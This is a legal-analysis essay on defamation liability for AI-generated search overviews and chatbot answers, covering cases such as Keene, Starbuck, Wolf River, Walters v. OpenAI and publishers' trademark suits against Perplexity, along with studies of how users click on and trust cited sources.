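James Keene also has witnesses. Relatives, friends and acquaintances saw two of the AI overviews he is suing over, according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). Keene went to prison for a drug conspiracy and helped the FBI gather evidence there against a suspected serial killer, a story later made into the television series *Black Bird*. In May and June 2025, searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth" allegedly produced overviews saying that Keene was serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. The system had apparently confused him with the suspected killer. On 14 September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let Keene's claim go forward on three of the four statements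 he had challenged.

### Carelessness

A private person or company suing in the United States generally has to prove at least negligence. For a newspaper, the test is whether the reporter and editors took reasonable care over the article. Nobody at Google saw the sentence about Wolf River before the user did, so the inquiry has to turn to the people who designed, tested and monitored the system, and to whether a reasonable company would have prevented this kind of mistake.

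Mistakes of this kind predate AI. In Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders (1985), a credit agency told five subscribers that a Vermont building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. The actual filer was a former employee of the contractor. The agency paid a 17-year-old student to read court filings, the student mixed up the two, and the agency skipped its usual check with the contractor. A court can find the agency careless on those facts without asking what the student meant.

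A provider can compare an answer with its sources before showing it. In Wolf River's case, searching the attorney general's announcement for the company's name would have shown that it wasn't there. The Munich court thought a provider could reasonably run at least an automatic check of this kind, as Keystone Law's *Defamatory AI summaries* explains. Failing to use a simple safeguard does not prove negligence by itself, and a jury would also want to know how often the check raises false alarms. Still, it gives Wolf River a more specific argument than the complaint that AI makes mistakes. A Georgia court rejected that more general kind of argument in Walters v. OpenAI because it would have amounted to strict liability, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

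Battle v. Microsoft has produced no public decision about fault, because a federal judge in Maryland sent the dispute to private arbitration in October 2024. Jeffery Battle, a veteran who runs an aerospace education business, sued in 2023 after Microsoft's Bing search engine merged him with Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had gone to prison for conspiring to wage war against the United States. Bing's summary described the businessman's career and then continued with "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years". Each part was roughly true of one of the men, but joining them with "However" falsely implied that both were about the same man.

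In England and most of Canada, a libel claimant need not prove carelessness, so providers face more risk there. But UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) reported in November 2025 that no British court had given judgment on AI-generated defamation. In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million over an AI Overview that allegedly listed him as convicted of sexual assault and of luring a child online, and as being on the national sex offender registry. He discontinued the suit on 29 July (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*), so the Ontario court will not decide this test case.

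### Actual malice without an author

Starbuck and Keene have more to prove because they are treated as public figures in their cases. Each must show "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the provider knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

When the defendant is an organisation, the claimant must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. At a newspaper, those people are usually the reporter and the editor. When a model has just generated the sentence, they might be engineers, complaints staff, or possibly nobody. Starbuck had written to Google's legal department, and Google said that lawyers do not control what the AI produces. Adams was not persuaded that she could rule the lawyers out, because running such a system is "certainly a team effort". She left the matter for discovery, when each side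 must hand over its records.

Some of the evidence she accepted for now looks weak. Starbuck says the AI confessed to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but would not disregard it before discovery. She also noted that the AI had allegedly made up its sources, and that courts have treated fabrication as a sign of actual malice. But those cases involved human writers, who know when they are inventing a source. A model's fabrication doesn't by itself show that anyone at Google knew about it.

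Because an AI answer has no human author, Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models?* that a court should judge actual malice by what the company's people knew, and that carrying on after a warning might show it. On this view, most public figures have little hope of winning a claim over the first false answer, and their cases depend mainly on what happens after they complain.

### Harm

Wolf River can describe its losses in detail. In March 2025, one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even though the chief executive had assured him that the overview was false. A non-profit dropped two projects together worth about $174,000, citing lawsuits by the attorney general. Including two smaller losses, the deals valued in the complaint total about $390,000.

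Wolf River wants far more than that. It told Google that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024, and later estimated its damages at between $110 million and $210 million. Most of that would have to rest on customers who never got in touch. Nobody can name them, because a person who reads that the attorney general is suing a company will usually just call another one. A fall in sales can also have many causes, and the listed cancellations prove only a small part of the sum. Even so, Volokh considers the case considerably stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of tangible losses.

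American law sometimes lets a jury presume harm. In the bankruptcy case, the contractor received $50,000 in presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages. The Supreme Court let the award stand without proof of actual malice because the confidential credit report was not a matter of public concern. A state lawsuit against a solar company for cheating consumers probably is a matter of public concern. If so, Wolf River has to prove actual malice to recover presumed damages, and otherwise has to show its actual losses.

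Starbuck relied on emotional distress, including his fear that someone might attack his family because of the false accusations. Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where he lives, requires proof of damage. Adams held that emotional distress is enough under that law, at least at the complaint stage. When Starbuck sued in October 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. None of the later rulings described here awarded them either.

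### What changes after a complaint

A complaint can be better evidence against an AI provider than against a newspaper because courts judge actual malice at the time of publication. If the victim complains the day after a newspaper prints a false story, the complaint does not show what the editor knew when the story was printed. An AI tool, however, may repeat the falsehood to another user after someone at the company has read the complaint.

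Keene is trying to use this. He says that he complained three times between May and July 2025, and that Google apologised and blamed the statements on an unexplained error by its AI. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the amended complaint he filed in October 2026, which adds new examples. He alleges that on 15 June 2026 an overview again said he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. This repeats a false claim from the year before in almost the same words. In July another overview called him a "successful drug/gun dealer", and in September a third called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin".

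The repeated claim about a life sentence seems by far the strongest part of Keene's case, provided he can show that his complaints reached people who could have done something about it. Keene also says he never sold guns, but Google would not have learned that from a complaint about a murder sentence. One could argue that after three apologies Google knew its system was unreliable about him and was reckless to let it keep answering. A court might accept that as evidence of negligence more readily than as proof of actual malice, which normally concerns the particular statement.

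Starbuck's list has the same problem. Four of his 22 examples repeat the claim that he took part in the Capitol riot of January 2021, while the claim about the shooting first appears in October 2025. He sent letters to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August, before any of the 22 examples, but did not attach them to his complaint. If the letters named the riot and not the shooting, Google may have known that the riot claim was false without knowing about the shooting claim.

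If Google accepts a complaint about what an AI answer says about a person and wants to comply, it can stop showing AI answers for searches that include the person's name, block a particular claim, or try to correct whatever misleads the model. It can't delete a page, as it would with an article or a forum post, because the system may write a new text each time someone asks.

Blocking is the most reliable of these, and Volokh has suggested that a company should do it when it receives a specific complaint. But it is crude. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because the chatbot had described him as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. Such a filter also blocks true statements about the person and about anyone else with the same name. A narrower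 block on "Northgate" together with "attorney general" would suppress an accurate answer if the attorney general did sue Northgate next year, and it might still miss "state prosecutors have taken Northgate to court".

Google argued in Delaware that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams did not require him to do so at that stage. The point would matter a great deal at trial, because a company that tried a sensible remedy and failed is in a different position from one that only apologised.

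Regeneration may also affect how long a victim has to sue. UK Human Rights Blog gives the limit as one year from publication in Britain and two in Florida. If every new answer counts as a new publication, the time starts again with each one. Under English law, however, the period runs from the first publication if the same publisher later repeats substantially the same statement to the public. Keene's two overviews about Butner would probably count as the same statement under such a rule, but a court would have to compare the texts of each pair of answers.

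### When the source page was wrong

So far, the system has introduced the error. If instead the customer on Page A lied, and the AI tool accurately repeats the false claim that Northgate kept a deposit, the repetition rule makes the provider a republisher. In the United States, Section 230 may then protect the provider. If it does not, Northgate still has to prove fault, and the tool's accuracy in repeating the claim counts in the provider's favour.

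Relying on a source helps the provider most against a public figure. A company that repeats what a page says, with no reason to doubt it, neither knows that the statement is false nor recklessly disregards the truth. A complaint changes less when the answer accurately repeats a page than when it confuses two companies. If Northgate writes that the customer is lying, the provider learns only that Northgate denies the story, which most companies would do whether or not it was true. The Second Circuit remarked in *Edwards* that mere denials, however vehement, do little to alert a conscientious reporter to an error. By contrast, if a letter points out that the lawsuit on Page B concerns Northfield, the provider can quickly confirm it.

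For negligence, the quality of the source probably matters more than the accuracy of the summary. Relying on a careful newspaper is usually reasonable, which is the idea behind the wire service defence. Presenting an anonymous review as established fact is harder to justify, and a journalist who did so without calling the company would look careless. A provider might answer that its users want to know what reviewers write and that it cannot investigate every review. That is a fair argument for reporting that a reviewer made the claim, but a weaker one for stating the claim as fact. The provider's conduct is also harder to defend if the page's owner has corrected or removed the review and the system keeps using an old copy, because the provider can detect the change without investigating whether the review is true.

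English law gives the provider less credit for accuracy, because the defence of truth still requires proof that Northgate really kept the deposit.

Real answers mix both kinds of error. In its complaint, Wolf River denies that any cited page mentioned a lawsuit against the company, but not that some of the cited reviewers complained about sales pressure. The overview may therefore have repeated a few customers' complaints accurately, but it listed them under the heading "Key points about the lawsuit against Wolf River Electric", which presented them as part of a case brought by the state. A court that checked only whether each customer complaint had a source would miss most of the damage.

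## Whose statement do readers take the answer to be?

The Wolf River customer who cancelled his contract evidently believed Google's overview. It is less clear whether he took the claim to be Google's own or a linked page's. Under the German and Australian tests, whether a provider has adopted a statement as its own can depend on whose statement a reasonable user would take it to be, but the Munich and Berlin courts cited no evidence about users.

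Most of the existing evidence is about whether people open the links and trust the answers, rather than whom they take to be speaking.

### How often do users open the sources?

The best-known figures on how often users click links come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew studied 900 American adults who had agreed to install an app that tracked their browsing. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, and 12,593 of these (18%) produced an AI summary. On pages with a summary, users clicked a link inside it in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked a result in 15%. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

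The app recorded the addresses people visited but not what they saw, so Pew repeated the searches between 7 and 17 April to find out which ones produced a summary. Some users may have seen a different page in March. Pew also collected at most three links from each summary, although 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources, and it looked only at the user's next step. Someone who opened an ordinary result first and a cited source afterwards would not count towards the 1%. On the other hand, if a page appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew counted any click on it as a click from the summary. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but the errors would have to be very large for clicking on cited sources to be common.

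The gap between 8% and 15% is weaker evidence, because summaries do not appear at random and some of the gap would probably exist without AI. Pew found summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types a bank's name probably wants the bank's website, while someone who asks when the bank closes may need only one line.

In the Northgate example, a user who opened Page B would see that the lawsuit concerned Northfield. If the search were typical, only about one visit in a hundred would lead directly to a cited page, which might not be Page B. People about to pay for solar panels may check sources more often, but Pew's figures combine all kinds of searches.

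These figures support the Munich judges' comparison of an overview with a headline that people read without the article. The Berlin judges thought users recognise an overview as a summary of other people's pages, and the figures do not refute this, because people can notice a link without opening it. In the layout that LG Berlin II described, a box beside the text, or below it on a phone, shows the relevant pages. A user might glance at the names there and conclude that those websites made the claims, but browsing records cannot show whether anyone does.

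### Do citations make people believe an answer?

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a live question-answering experiment on the effect of citations. Participants received answers from a commercial chatbot with no citations, one citation or five, and the citations were either relevant or random. The researchers recorded whether participants checked the citations and asked them how much they trusted the answers.

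Participants trusted answers with citations significantly more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers significantly less. The researchers' description suggests that participants chose whether to check, so checking may have lowered their trust, or those who already had doubts may have been more likely to check. "Significantly" here means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the differences, which may still be small.

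The finding about random citations gives some support to Henderson and colleagues' warning that a citation beside an invented claim can make things worse for a provider. Northgate could use the finding to argue that the two links below the false sentence about the attorney general made customers more likely to believe it. That would help prove harm, and it might also help prove carelessness, since the provider chose to attach links without making sure they supported the text.

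The experiment does not show whose statement participants thought they were reading. They may have trusted an answer more because they assumed that the cited page made the claim, which would fit the Berlin court's view. Or they may have trusted it more because they thought the chatbot had done its research, much as readers trust a historian whose book has footnotes but still regard the book as the historian's own work. Both explanations predict higher trust, even when the citations are random, as long as most people don't look at them closely.

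### Whom do people hold responsible?

Surveys about blame come closer to the legal question. For *Generative AI and Audiences*, Ipsos surveyed 2,000 UK adults aged 16 to 75 online in April and May 2025 and held six online workshops. It found that 63% looked to government and independent regulators to govern AI, but that people still held media brands directly responsible. It also found that 43% would be more likely to trust the use of AI in news if someone fact-checked the output.

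The survey was about AI in the media generally, so many respondents may have been thinking of a broadcaster that uses AI in its own work. It is natural to hold the broadcaster responsible in that case, but much less fair if a search company's software misreported what the broadcaster said. If people also blame sources for search tools' errors, the newspaper behind Page B could lose readers' trust over a sentence it never printed.

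Even so, such a survey would help a provider little in court. Someone can blame a newspaper for an error and still understand that Google's software wrote the sentence. People can also hold several parties responsible at once, as defamation law does. For a survey to help decide whether the provider adopted a statement as its own, respondents would have to see an actual answer and be asked who is making the claim before being asked who should be liable for it.

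### Walters v. OpenAI

A reader may think the provider is speaking and still not take the answer as a statement of fact. In May 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI partly on this ground, in the leading American decision on chatbot warnings.

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights. On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights organisation, sued the attorney general of Washington state over his office's investigations. Frederick Riehl edited AmmoLand.com, a gun rights website, and sat on the foundation's board. He had been friends with Walters for more than ten years. Riehl received a press release about the lawsuit with a link to the complaint.

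Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation and supplied only the link. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes what followed. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet or read documents. Riehl entered the link again and got a summary of a different case, about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. When he tried once more, the output named Mark Walters as the defendant. ChatGPT then produced a paragraph supposedly from the complaint and gave a case number that belonged to an unrelated lawsuit.

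Riehl had received several warnings. A line directly below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". OpenAI displayed another warning when users signed up or logged in, and in its terms of use it advised them to check the output. Riehl had accepted those terms in January and again that day, when he bought the paid version. When he asked for news reports about the case, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the foundation sued.

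Riehl also had his own reasons for doubt. ChatGPT had given him "flat-out fictional" answers before, he had the real complaint, and he knew that Walters was not the foundation's treasurer. He looked online for the accusation, found nothing, and called the head of the foundation, who told him it was made up. According to Loeb & Loeb, Riehl knew within an hour and a half that the summary was false. He never published the accusation, and when he and Walters entered the same questions the next day, they could not reproduce it.

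According to a footnote in OpenAI's memorandum, Riehl testified that at one point he suspected the output might describe some other lawsuit against Walters, which ChatGPT had found in files outside the public internet. OpenAI answered that no reasonable user could have understood the output that way. But Riehl considered for a while that it might have some basis, even though he was an experienced user who knew Walters well and had seen the warnings.

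Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. In Georgia, a claimant must show that people could reasonably understand the statement as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff". Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output that way. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her reasoning that a user with Riehl's experience, who had received the repeated disclaimers, would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". Cason also held that the output had no defamatory meaning because Riehl did not believe it.

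She gave two further reasons, each sufficient by itself. First, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what precautions a reasonable company would have taken, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to avoid such errors industry-leading. Second, Walters conceded that he had suffered no harm. He had also never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a claimant can recover punitive damages.

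### Can a general warning stop a sentence from being a factual claim?

In a brief filed before the ruling, Walters called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who admits that a story may be untrue and then tells it anyway (Law360, *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*). The comparison is good because, under the repetition rule, expressing doubt does not reliably protect someone who passes on an accusation.

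In its memorandum, OpenAI cites as precedent a 2021 New York decision that rejected a claim over a statement with a disclaimer about its accuracy. It also cites a case about the remark that a news network "really literally is paid Russian propaganda", which the court thought no reasonable viewer would take as a claim of objective fact. But viewers discount a remark like that because they recognise exaggeration, whereas users who read that ChatGPT makes mistakes learn only that something offered as fact may be false. The warning is the same for accurate and inaccurate answers, so users can't work out from it which ones to discount.

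The judge's phrase about verification raises a difficulty, because a reader who tries to verify an accusation has understood it as a factual claim. The ruling is still easy to defend on Riehl's facts, because ChatGPT had just replied that it could not open the document it then purported to summarise. The warnings alone would be a much weaker basis. Goldman points out that if they are enough to defeat a defamation claim, no lawsuit of this type can succeed. He also thinks the case was so weak that it offers only limited lessons.

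A court could have reached the same result on harm alone. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, notes that an English claimant must show serious harm to reputation, which is difficult if the only reader did not believe the statement. A ruling on that ground would leave open whether the statement was a factual claim, and a later claimant whose customers did believe the AI would not first have to overcome the warnings.

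AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from an American think tank, welcomes the emphasis on warnings. It argues that the ruling encourages AI companies to warn users and reduce errors, and encourages journalists to check what they print. If a newspaper prints the falsehood anyway, the victim has a better chance of winning a case against the newspaper. This works reasonably well when the reader is a journalist, but Wolf River's customers had no professional duty to check anything. They cancelled their orders and published nothing, so the company had no newspaper to sue instead.

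### When the answer appears unasked

Most of the facts that defeated Walters's claim are missing when an AI Overview appears above the search results. Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot, accepted its terms twice, and typed his questions directly above a warning. Someone who searches for Northgate on Google may get an overview without asking for one. Google warns of mistakes on a help page, but people can search without ever visiting it. In the Munich case, the overview itself carried no warning. LG München I recorded that users could click three dots beside the overview to open a box with information about the source.

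The version of ChatGPT that Riehl used also had no internet access, and he could see this in its replies. An overview follows a search and comes with links, which suggest that the system has read the relevant pages. If the finding about random citations also holds for search pages, the links increase people's trust in the same text that a warning is meant to make them doubt.

Riehl could compare the output with the complaint, but a homeowner who asks whether anyone has sued Northgate usually asks because he doesn't know. Cason also pointed out that the only reader did not believe the accusation. That point would not help Google against Wolf River, which can name customers who apparently did believe it.

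The ruling could still help Google. Goldman suggests that users knowing AI makes things up may count against a finding of defamation, and many more people know this now than in 2023. If Google put a clear warning beside every overview, its position would be closer to OpenAI's. But Tedone expects the assumption behind the ruling to become harder to defend as people come to trust AI and use it in everyday decisions, despite disclaimers.

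A general warning also gives readers less reason to doubt an answer as the tool becomes more accurate. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the cited pages supported nearly nine in ten of the claims in AI Overviews. A user who knew this could reasonably rely on a sentence about Northgate for many purposes, even while accepting that it might be wrong. So it is not obvious that a reasonable person who reads "AI can make mistakes" should stop treating the answer as a statement of fact.

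### How people read and how they ought to read

If a survey found that 80% of users take an overview to be Google's own statement, the Berlin judges could accept that figure and still hold that a reasonably attentive user would notice the links and understand that the content came from elsewhere. The "reasonable user" is partly a description of real people and partly a standard of how much care the law requires of them, which no survey can determine.

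Courts also differ on whose reading counts. Cason imagined a reasonable person in Riehl's position, with his experience and the documents he had. LG München I, quoting Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, looked for the meaning an unprejudiced and sensible public would find in the words. That approach considers the surrounding circumstances only if the audience could recognise them, so a warning on the screen could count in Germany, but what Riehl knew about his friend would not. Evidence about the general public is therefore more useful in Germany, while in Georgia a single reader's testimony may decide the case.

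Data can still test the factual assumptions in a judgment. Google argued in Munich that users know they should not trust AI blindly. That may well be true, but Pew's figures suggest that users seldom check the links, at least in the United States. The Berlin court assumed that users do not expect Google to create content, but neither clicks nor trust ratings directly measure what users expect.

A court can also sensibly expect only so much care from readers. If people open a cited source in about 1% of visits, hardly anyone behaves like a reasonable user who always checks. That standard may be defensible where careless readers bear the loss themselves, as when someone skips the small print and buys a bad product. In defamation the loss falls on Northgate, which cannot make its customers read more carefully, so judges have a good reason to start from how people actually read.

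A customer who believes the answer "Yes, Northgate has been sued by the attorney general" has not misread it. The opposing concern, that speakers should not have to answer for every hasty misreading, therefore does not apply here. The Munich court respected that concern when it refused to prohibit a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves.

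## Do quotation, attribution and paraphrase change whose statement it is?

A provider controls how its tool words, attributes and lays out an answer. Under the repetition rule, these choices matter little, because anyone who repeats an accusation is usually liable for it. Under Section 230, the result depends on who created or developed the information, and under the German standard, it depends on who a reasonable user would think is taking responsibility for it. A design that protects a provider in one country may therefore not protect it in another.

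Assume for now that the customer on Page A lied and that Northgate returned the deposit.

### Quoting word for word

Under the repetition rule, even an accurate quotation of the review repeats the accusation. Section 230 puts a quoting provider in a much better position, because the customer wrote every word of the accusation. But quoting only part of a review can change its meaning. Suppose a different review reads, "I thought Northgate kept my deposit, but my bank had lost it." Quoting only "Northgate kept my deposit" would be verbatim but would create a new libel, much like Kozinski's example of the editor who deletes the word "not".

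When LG München I in Germany held that Google had adopted the customer reviews, it noted that Google's sentences did not appear word for word in those reviews. A provider could therefore argue that a sentence that does appear there, and that the answer puts in quotation marks, remains the reviewer's. That seems right, especially as German courts are supposed to be cautious about finding adoption, but none appears to have decided the point for an AI answer. German law also covers people who spread someone else's claim, and the Munich order forbids Google to make or spread the listed claims. A provider that quotes would therefore still need an intermediary's protection, and would have to act once Northgate reported an obvious violation.

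### Naming the source in the sentence

Attributing a claim, as in "According to a customer review on Page A, Northgate did not return a deposit", helps the reader judge how much weight to give it. The attribution doesn't defeat the repetition rule, although it may help the provider show that it took reasonable care.

Section 230 does not mention attribution. Adding "according to Page A" to an answer does not change whether the customer supplied the accusation or the model invented it. Attribution may still matter indirectly. The judge who denied protection to Chelsea Filer, the critic of the Utah residential programme, relied on the fact that readers would not have thought she was quoting anyone. A provider whose system names the source in the sentence could distinguish her case on that ground.

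Attribution ought to help most under the German standard, which depends on outward appearance, but it has to name somebody. The passages LG München I quotes from the overviews use vaguer wording, such as that the publisher "is known for" dubious practices or that "there are indications" of scams. The judges read "is known for" as a factual claim that a fairly large group of people knew of such practices. Vague attribution can therefore make an accusation worse. If a single customer complained, "Northgate is known for keeping deposits" claims more than "Northgate kept a deposit", although it may sound more cautious.

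The Munich judges might not have accepted even a proper attribution, because their reasoning about the reworded reviews, taken literally, also covers attributed paraphrases. That would be harsh, because a user who reads "according to a customer review" can see who is making the accusation.

### Leaving the source to a link

Output 4, "Northgate did not return a customer's deposit", credits its source only in a link. It states the accusation as fact, whereas output 3 reports that a customer made it. Under the repetition rule, the provider is a republisher in both cases, but for output 4 it cannot argue that it reported an accusation neutrally. Under Section 230, the link to Page A helps show that the accusation came from the customer, but it does not settle who "created" the sentence.

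The two German courts gave links different weight. The Munich judges held that a speaker is liable even if readers can check the statement. The Berlin court, according to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), emphasised that each statement in the overview was backed by a link to the corresponding search result. The Berlin reasoning would protect output 4, at least if the layout made the connection to Page A clear.

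A provider will find it hard to persuade a court that a reasonable user relies on links to see who is speaking if its advertising tells users to skip them. The reference publisher Britannica (2025) quotes such advertising in its lawsuit against the AI search company Perplexity, which promised that users could "Skip the links" and read "a single, comprehensive answer" instead.

### Joining sources and answering "yes"

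Combining pages can create a new accusation even when the answer makes no mistake. Suppose a customer writes on Page A that Northgate kept a deposit, and a company register lists Helen Ward as Northgate's owner. The answer "Helen Ward's company kept a customer's deposit" follows from the two pages, but neither contains it, and it extends the accusation to Ward, whom the customer never mentioned.

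Under the repetition rule, Ward could sue over the sentence if readers would take it to reflect on her personally. In a Section 230 dispute, the provider would cite the protected map pins, because the sentence stays within what the two pages imply. Ward would reply that no other person had accused her of anything. LG München I described Google's statements as new statements based on evaluating and linking the content of different websites. On that reasoning, even a correct combination would be the provider's own statement.

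The opening "Yes" has a similar effect. A neighbour who answers "Yes" to the question "Did he steal it?" has accused him of theft, even if the person asking has not.

However, "Yes" adds little if a source page answers the same question. If Page B had reported a lawsuit against Northgate, "Yes, according to Page B" would only repeat that report. "Yes" matters most when the sources don't settle the question. Suppose a user asks whether Northgate is a scam, and two of its 200 reviews call it one. The two reviewers are responsible for their opinions, but the judgment that these outweigh the other 198 reviews comes from the system alone. It would be hard to attribute that judgment to the reviewers under any of the three regimes.

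A system can avoid this risk when answering a yes-or-no question. For the original question, it could write, "Neither page reports a lawsuit against Northgate. Page B concerns Northfield Solar, a different company."

### Headings, advice and the order of sources

According to SKW Schwarz, the advice in the Munich overviews included being extremely cautious, cancelling subscriptions in time and not paying unjustified demands. This is good evidence that the provider adopted the accusation as its own, because the advice makes sense only if the accusation is true. It would also defeat any claim to neutral reporting. However, advice is neither true nor false, and none of the statements the court prohibited was advice.

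In the United States, Section 230 did not cover the remarks that Nik Richie added to posts on The Dirty, and a heading that the model wrote resembles those remarks. A heading like "Customer complaints" would not make a provider liable, because it is not defamatory, but the heading about "the lawsuit against Wolf River Electric" contained the accusation.

Choosing and ranking sources does the least to change whose statement an answer is, although *Suddeth* and *Anderson* suggest different answers on whether Section 230 covers it. In the Berlin case, evidence that Google steered its selection towards particular sellers might have counted against the company. The Munich judges observed that an overview weighs data in a way users cannot readily see, and so shapes the answer they get, but did not suggest that ranking alone would make Google the speaker.

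### The five Northgate outputs compared

The table applies the three regimes to the five outputs from the first section, again assuming that the customer lied about the deposit. The repetition column does not account for fault or any special protection for online services. "Uncertain" means that courts disagree or have not ruled on a similar case.

| Output | Repetition rule: has the provider published the accusation? | Section 230: does it protect the provider? | German standard: is it the provider's own statement? |
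|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Links with titles | Probably not. A link only points to the accusation, unless a title contains it. | Yes. Other people wrote the pages and titles. | No. This is an ordinary search result, so duties begin with notice. |
| 2. Verbatim quotation with source | Yes. Quoting an accusation repeats it. | Yes, if the quotation is fair. The customer wrote the words. | Uncertain, probably not. The wording and the quotation marks show whose claim it is. |
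| 3. Paraphrase with source named | Yes. Naming the customer is no defence. | Uncertain, probably yes. The customer supplied the accusation, but the software wrote the sentence. | Uncertain. The attribution signals distance, but the Munich court treated rewording as adoption. |
| 4. Faithful summary with a link | Yes. The answer also presents the accusation as fact. | Uncertain. The accusation is the customer's, but nothing in the sentence separates his words from the system's. | Uncertain. The Munich reasoning makes it Google's own, and the Berlin reasoning does not. |
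| 5. "Yes, Northgate has been sued by the attorney general" | Yes, as the original publisher. Nobody else made the accusation. | Uncertain, probably not. The system supplied what makes the sentence defamatory. | Yes, under the Munich and Aachen rulings. The Berlin court had no such error before it. |

The entries in the repetition column stay the same from output 2 to output 4, while those in the other two columns become less certain. Training a system to use "according to" would help a provider more in Germany than in England.

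### When the answer names the wrong source

Suppose output 5 read, "According to the Valley Courier, the attorney general has sued Northgate." Northgate would have the same complaint as before. The newspaper would now have one too, because it correctly reported a lawsuit against Northfield and readers would think it had got the story wrong. Northgate's lawyer might write to the newspaper before writing to the provider.

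A made-up quotation can defame the person who supposedly said it, as the US Supreme Court recognised in Masson v. New Yorker (1991). But the publishers suing Perplexity have relied on trademark law. In a "false designation of origin" claim, the plaintiff argues that someone used a name in a way likely to confuse people about who made or approved something, and in a "dilution" claim, that someone weakened or tarnished a famous name. Section 230 doesn't affect intellectual property law, so publishers can bring these claims without arguing about who provided the information.

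Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, and the New York Post brought the first of these suits in October 2024. Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company Inc v Perplexity AI Inc* (2025) quotes their allegation that Perplexity generates "made-up text (hallucinations)" and attributes it to their publications. In August 2025 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the suit or move it to California, Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can’t Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025) reports. Perplexity's motion concerned only jurisdiction and venue, so she did not have to decide whether a false attribution breaks trademark law. In its answer to the complaint, Perplexity said that merely citing a source does not suggest an affiliation with it, according to Bloomberg Law's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI*.

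Encyclopaedia Britannica and the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster sued in September 2025 over presentation as well as content. According to Reed Smith's *Citation frustration when AI makes stuff up and gets sued for it*, they object to logos, source panels and summaries that imply endorsement or accuracy when the content is wrong or comes from somewhere else.

The New York Times sued Perplexity in December 2025, alleging that it misattributes content in two ways, by showing fabricated text beside the newspaper's trademarks and by leaving out parts of articles without telling readers. Such omissions could give readers a false idea of what the newspaper published even if every word on the screen were its own.

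In March 2026 the newspaper amended its complaint to add two of its businesses as claimants, the product review site Wirecutter and the sports site The Athletic. It gave one example for each, alleging that Perplexity had said Wirecutter praised a product when it had not, and had credited The Athletic with fabricated content.

Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026), filed on 17 April, relies on nominative fair use, the rule that lets people use a trademark to refer to its owner. The use must be necessary to identify the owner's product, take no more of the mark than is needed, and not suggest sponsorship or endorsement. Perplexity argues that a small "nytimes" label with a link to the article is a classic example. It adds that the complaint gives no example of made-up text credited to The New York Times itself or of Perplexity using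 the names in its advertising, and that the disputed text about The Athletic drew on a real article, which the answer linked to.

The fair use argument is convincing for correct citations. If it failed, trademark law would punish providers for citing sources correctly, which defamation law encourages. But the argument doesn't cover a false attribution, because nobody needs Wirecutter's name to identify a recommendation that Wirecutter never made. Perplexity describes its label as "tiny", which helps it to show that it took no more of the trademark than necessary, but in a German defamation case a tiny label would be poor evidence that users could see who was speaking. Naming the newspaper in plain text within the sentence would probably satisfy both trademark and defamation law.

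The closest ruling on false attribution came in a case against another AI company, Cohere. In November 2025, a judge in the same New York court let publishers pursue trademark and false designation claims over hallucinated articles shown with their trademarks, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025). She held only that the claims were plausible. Perplexity says its case differs because the publishers in *Cohere* could point to their trademarks in material promoting Cohere's model.

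The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune, which has a parallel suit, opposed Perplexity's motion in May 2026. No ruling on the motion appears to have come out by early December. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), ChatGPT Is Eating the World's map of the litigation as of 31 August, lists the Dow Jones, Britannica and New York Times suits and marks none as settled.

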